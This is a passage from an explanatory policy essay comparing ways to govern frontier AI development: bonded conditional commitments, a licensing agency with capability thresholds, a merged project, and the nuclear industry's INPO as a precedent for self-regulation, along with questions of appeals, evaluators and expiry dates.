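If four signatures were enough, the agreement could survive one refusal, but each company would want to be the one that refused. The four signatories would gain 2 each and the outsider 6. If a company were confident that the other four would sign, it would stay out, and if two companies did this, there would be no agreement.

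The promise also needs a penalty, because a company can still gain 2.5 by secretly breaking it. A forfeitable bond of more than 2.5 would remove the incentive if every breach were discovered, but the bond would have to exceed 5 if only half were. Mengesha suggests that companies forfeit such bonds if they fail to act on their own triggers.

A clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards when a rival lacks comparable ones, so it relaxes a commitment instead of adding one.

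The central body would only have to hold the bonds, count signatures and confirm that companies were complying. If it wrongly announced a breach, or hackers forged an announcement, the companies might start racing again. That would be a serious loss, though no worse than never having had an agreement.

### An agency or a merger

Under a law with capability thresholds, an agency tests models and can block any that cross a threshold without adequate safeguards. By July 2026, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. All three wanted a single body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access, according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*.

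An agency can deter firms from going fast without catching every violation. Suppose it stops some fast firms before they can use their systems, and nobody then gets the prize. In the two-firm example, ignoring the harm from a disaster, a firm with a careful rival no longer gains by going fast once the agency catches about 26% of fast firms. If the rival is also going fast, the agency has to catch just over half, so enforcement is easier before a race starts.

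Some people want a worldwide AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Critics object that governments agree less about AI than they did about nuclear technology in 1957, and that inspectors can't count software the way they count uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) replies that training a frontier model takes very expensive equipment and a lot of energy, and that model tests can provide evidence where governments disagree.

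A merged project removes domestic rivalry altogether, but if its managers misjudge a danger, no comparable developer remains to correct or contain the mistake.

| Form | Does cutting corners still pay? | If the central body errs | If somebody captures it | If hackers get in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reports and research | Yes | A wrong lesson spreads, but developers keep their own safeguards | It hides embarrassing accidents | They learn about unrepaired faults |
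| Common minimum standard | Not below the minimum, if someone enforces it | Developers may all trust a flawed test, but can do more | The minimum falls, or keeps out newcomers | They learn how to fool the test |
| Conditional commitments | Not if the expected penalty exceeds the gain | Companies resume racing or delay needlessly | Favoured companies escape penalties | They can forge news of a breach |
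| Agency with thresholds | Not if it catches enough violations | It passes a dangerous model or blocks a safe one | It spares its favourites and blocks their rivals | They steal its test methods and any models it holds |
| Merged project | Only to beat foreign rivals | No comparable developer can correct it | One group controls the technology | They steal or sabotage the leading model |

### The nuclear operators' institute

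American nuclear operators have shared reports and used a common standard for more than 45 years. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, months after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, because they realised that one company's accident could ruin them all.

*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter from the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO inspected nuclear plants at the time. A team of about 20 spent two weeks at each site every two years. About a third of the inspectors were permanent staff, and another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection only. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at how people worked, instead of working through a checklist.

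INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the operators' chief executives in a private room and revealed every plant's grade. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the grade at the meeting. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, but no plant had received one since the late 1980s.

Poor grades also cost money, because the operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), charged lower premiums for plants with top grades. A company that left INPO would have had to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and none had tried. INPO still keeps its evaluations from the public, but NEIL now receives copies, according to INPO's account in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*.

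INPO gained this influence over time. Some members challenged it in its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Its reputation grew after a confrontation over Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where inspectors reported serious safety problems from 1984 and some employees slept on the job. INPO's concerns prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, to shut the plant. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

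The industry's performance has improved greatly. In the 1980s, a typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible output in a year and shut down automatically about seven times. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* later put those figures at about 91% and zero, and reported that workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen by a factor of six. INPO says performance was still at record levels at the end of 2024. But emergency shutdowns had increased in late 2023 and early 2024, and INPO is struggling to halve the number of serious events from the 2021 level.

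It is unclear how much of the improvement INPO caused. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell note that the NRC also tightened its monitoring after Three Mile Island and closed several plants for years. Every utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined INPO by the end of 1980, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* attributes part of the rise in output to the sale of plants to private companies, whose shareholders bear the cost of outages. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive said that the operators' own teams deserve most of the credit.

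The absence of another accident like Three Mile Island is weaker evidence than it seems. A hundred reactors running for 45 years add up to 4,500 reactor-years. If such accidents happened once in every 5,000 reactor-years on average, there would still be a 41% chance of seeing none.

### Would companies in a race join?

INPO's members ran a small number of known reactor designs and were not racing one another to a new technology. A company didn't lose customers by telling other members about a faulty pump. But an AI developer that let in inspectors on loan from its rivals might reveal the methods that kept it ahead. It would need inspectors from elsewhere, who might know less about how frontier models work.

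The Deepwater Horizon commission expected similar trouble in the oil industry, where companies use more varied technology and guard it more closely. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, asked in his talk *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015) why the system works and why others can't replicate it.

Nuclear power is now a closer comparison with AI, because dozens of companies, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, found that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework. Eleven suppliers have joined altogether and INPO is talking to others, but voluntary membership looks weakest among the companies that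 most resemble AI developers.

Insurance may not carry over well either. NEIL covers damage at the nuclear plants themselves, and a federal law limits what operators owe other people after an accident. An AI insurer could likewise charge more if a developer's poor security made an expensive model easier to steal, but it could not pay claims after a catastrophe that destroyed it along with everyone else.

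INPO also had the backing of a regulator. Without one, self-policing can fail badly. In 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Banks such as Bear Stearns went on to seriously misjudge the housing market, and in 2008 the SEC's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

INPO may be turning into a single point of failure. The NRC uses operating data that INPO collects, and NEIL uses its evaluations. The NRC's chairman told Camacho that INPO's process is much more intrusive than his agency's, and he has defended plans to reduce federal inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If INPO misjudged a plant, the operator, the insurer and the regulator might all rely on the same mistake. The Union of Concerned Scientists has also asked whether an organisation funded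 by the industry can be impartial, and the blogger Devanney says that large utilities control INPO and have little desire for new competitors.

### Who can overrule the regulator?

An agency with the power to stop AI development could stop a safe model or act too slowly to stop a dangerous one. If it were captured, it could block every developer except a favourite, creating a monopoly without a merger. Having no agency doesn't remove this danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the Trump administration resisted an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves medicines, but that fear of cyberattacks drove it to improvise regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's models and then over one of OpenAI's. Officials who improvise have no settled threshold to apply, and companies can't tell in advance what will satisfy them.

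If an agency wrongly passes a dangerous model, the developer can still decide not to release it, so a disaster usually takes two mistakes. This protection disappears if the developer treats approval as a reason to stop looking for faults. A wrongful block takes only one mistake, but the agency can reverse it later. An agency that can only block models also has less power to abuse than a merged project, because it doesn't control the most capable AI.

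Using several licensed evaluators would make the system rely less on any one judgement, but the effect depends on how the agency combines their verdicts. Suppose each of three evaluators wrongly passes 10% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If one pass is enough, 27% of dangerous models get through. If a model needs three passes, only 0.1% of dangerous models get through, but 27% of safe ones are blocked. If two passes are enough, both error rates are just under 3%.

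Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, so it could look for a lenient one. An agency could prevent this by assigning evaluators at random. But three evaluations would need more skilled staff than one and could take longer. The evaluators might also disagree, which could make it hard for a developer to know what the rules required.

A right of appeal helps correct wrongful blocks, but if the block stays in force during a two-month appeal, a company with a safe model loses two months. If the block is lifted during the appeal, a dangerous model may be in use for that time. For the most dangerous capabilities, keeping the block in force and giving the appeal panel a short deadline would be safer. Companies also won't appeal approvals they didn't deserve. To correct those mistakes, the law would have to let evaluators or company staff appeal too.

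If the agency published its reasons, outside researchers could find errors and competitors could see whether it treated them equally. But careful reasons take time to write, and publishing a detailed account of how a model helped design a weapon would be dangerous. INPO also argues that people speak frankly to its inspectors because its reports stay private. An agency could publish its conclusions and show the sensitive evidence to a second body, though this would give hackers another target.

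Expiry dates stop a bad rule from lasting forever, but they also let companies end a good one by blocking its renewal whenever it comes up. If a threshold lapsed while Congress was deadlocked, developers might have no limit. Short expiry dates therefore suit emergency orders better than basic safety rules, which could stay in force until the agency had completed a review. More frequent reviews would keep the rules up to date but make it harder for developers to plan a training run that takes months.

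Separate national agencies could catch one another's mistakes, and no single government could capture them all. But each would need its own experts, and a developer might have to pass several different tests. Mengesha recommends compatible procedures instead of identical ones, so that countries can start separately and connect their systems later. Agencies could save time by accepting one another's approvals, but a company would need to convince only the most lenient agency. Even if each agency decided for itself, a model that one country approved could still cause a catastrophe in all the others.
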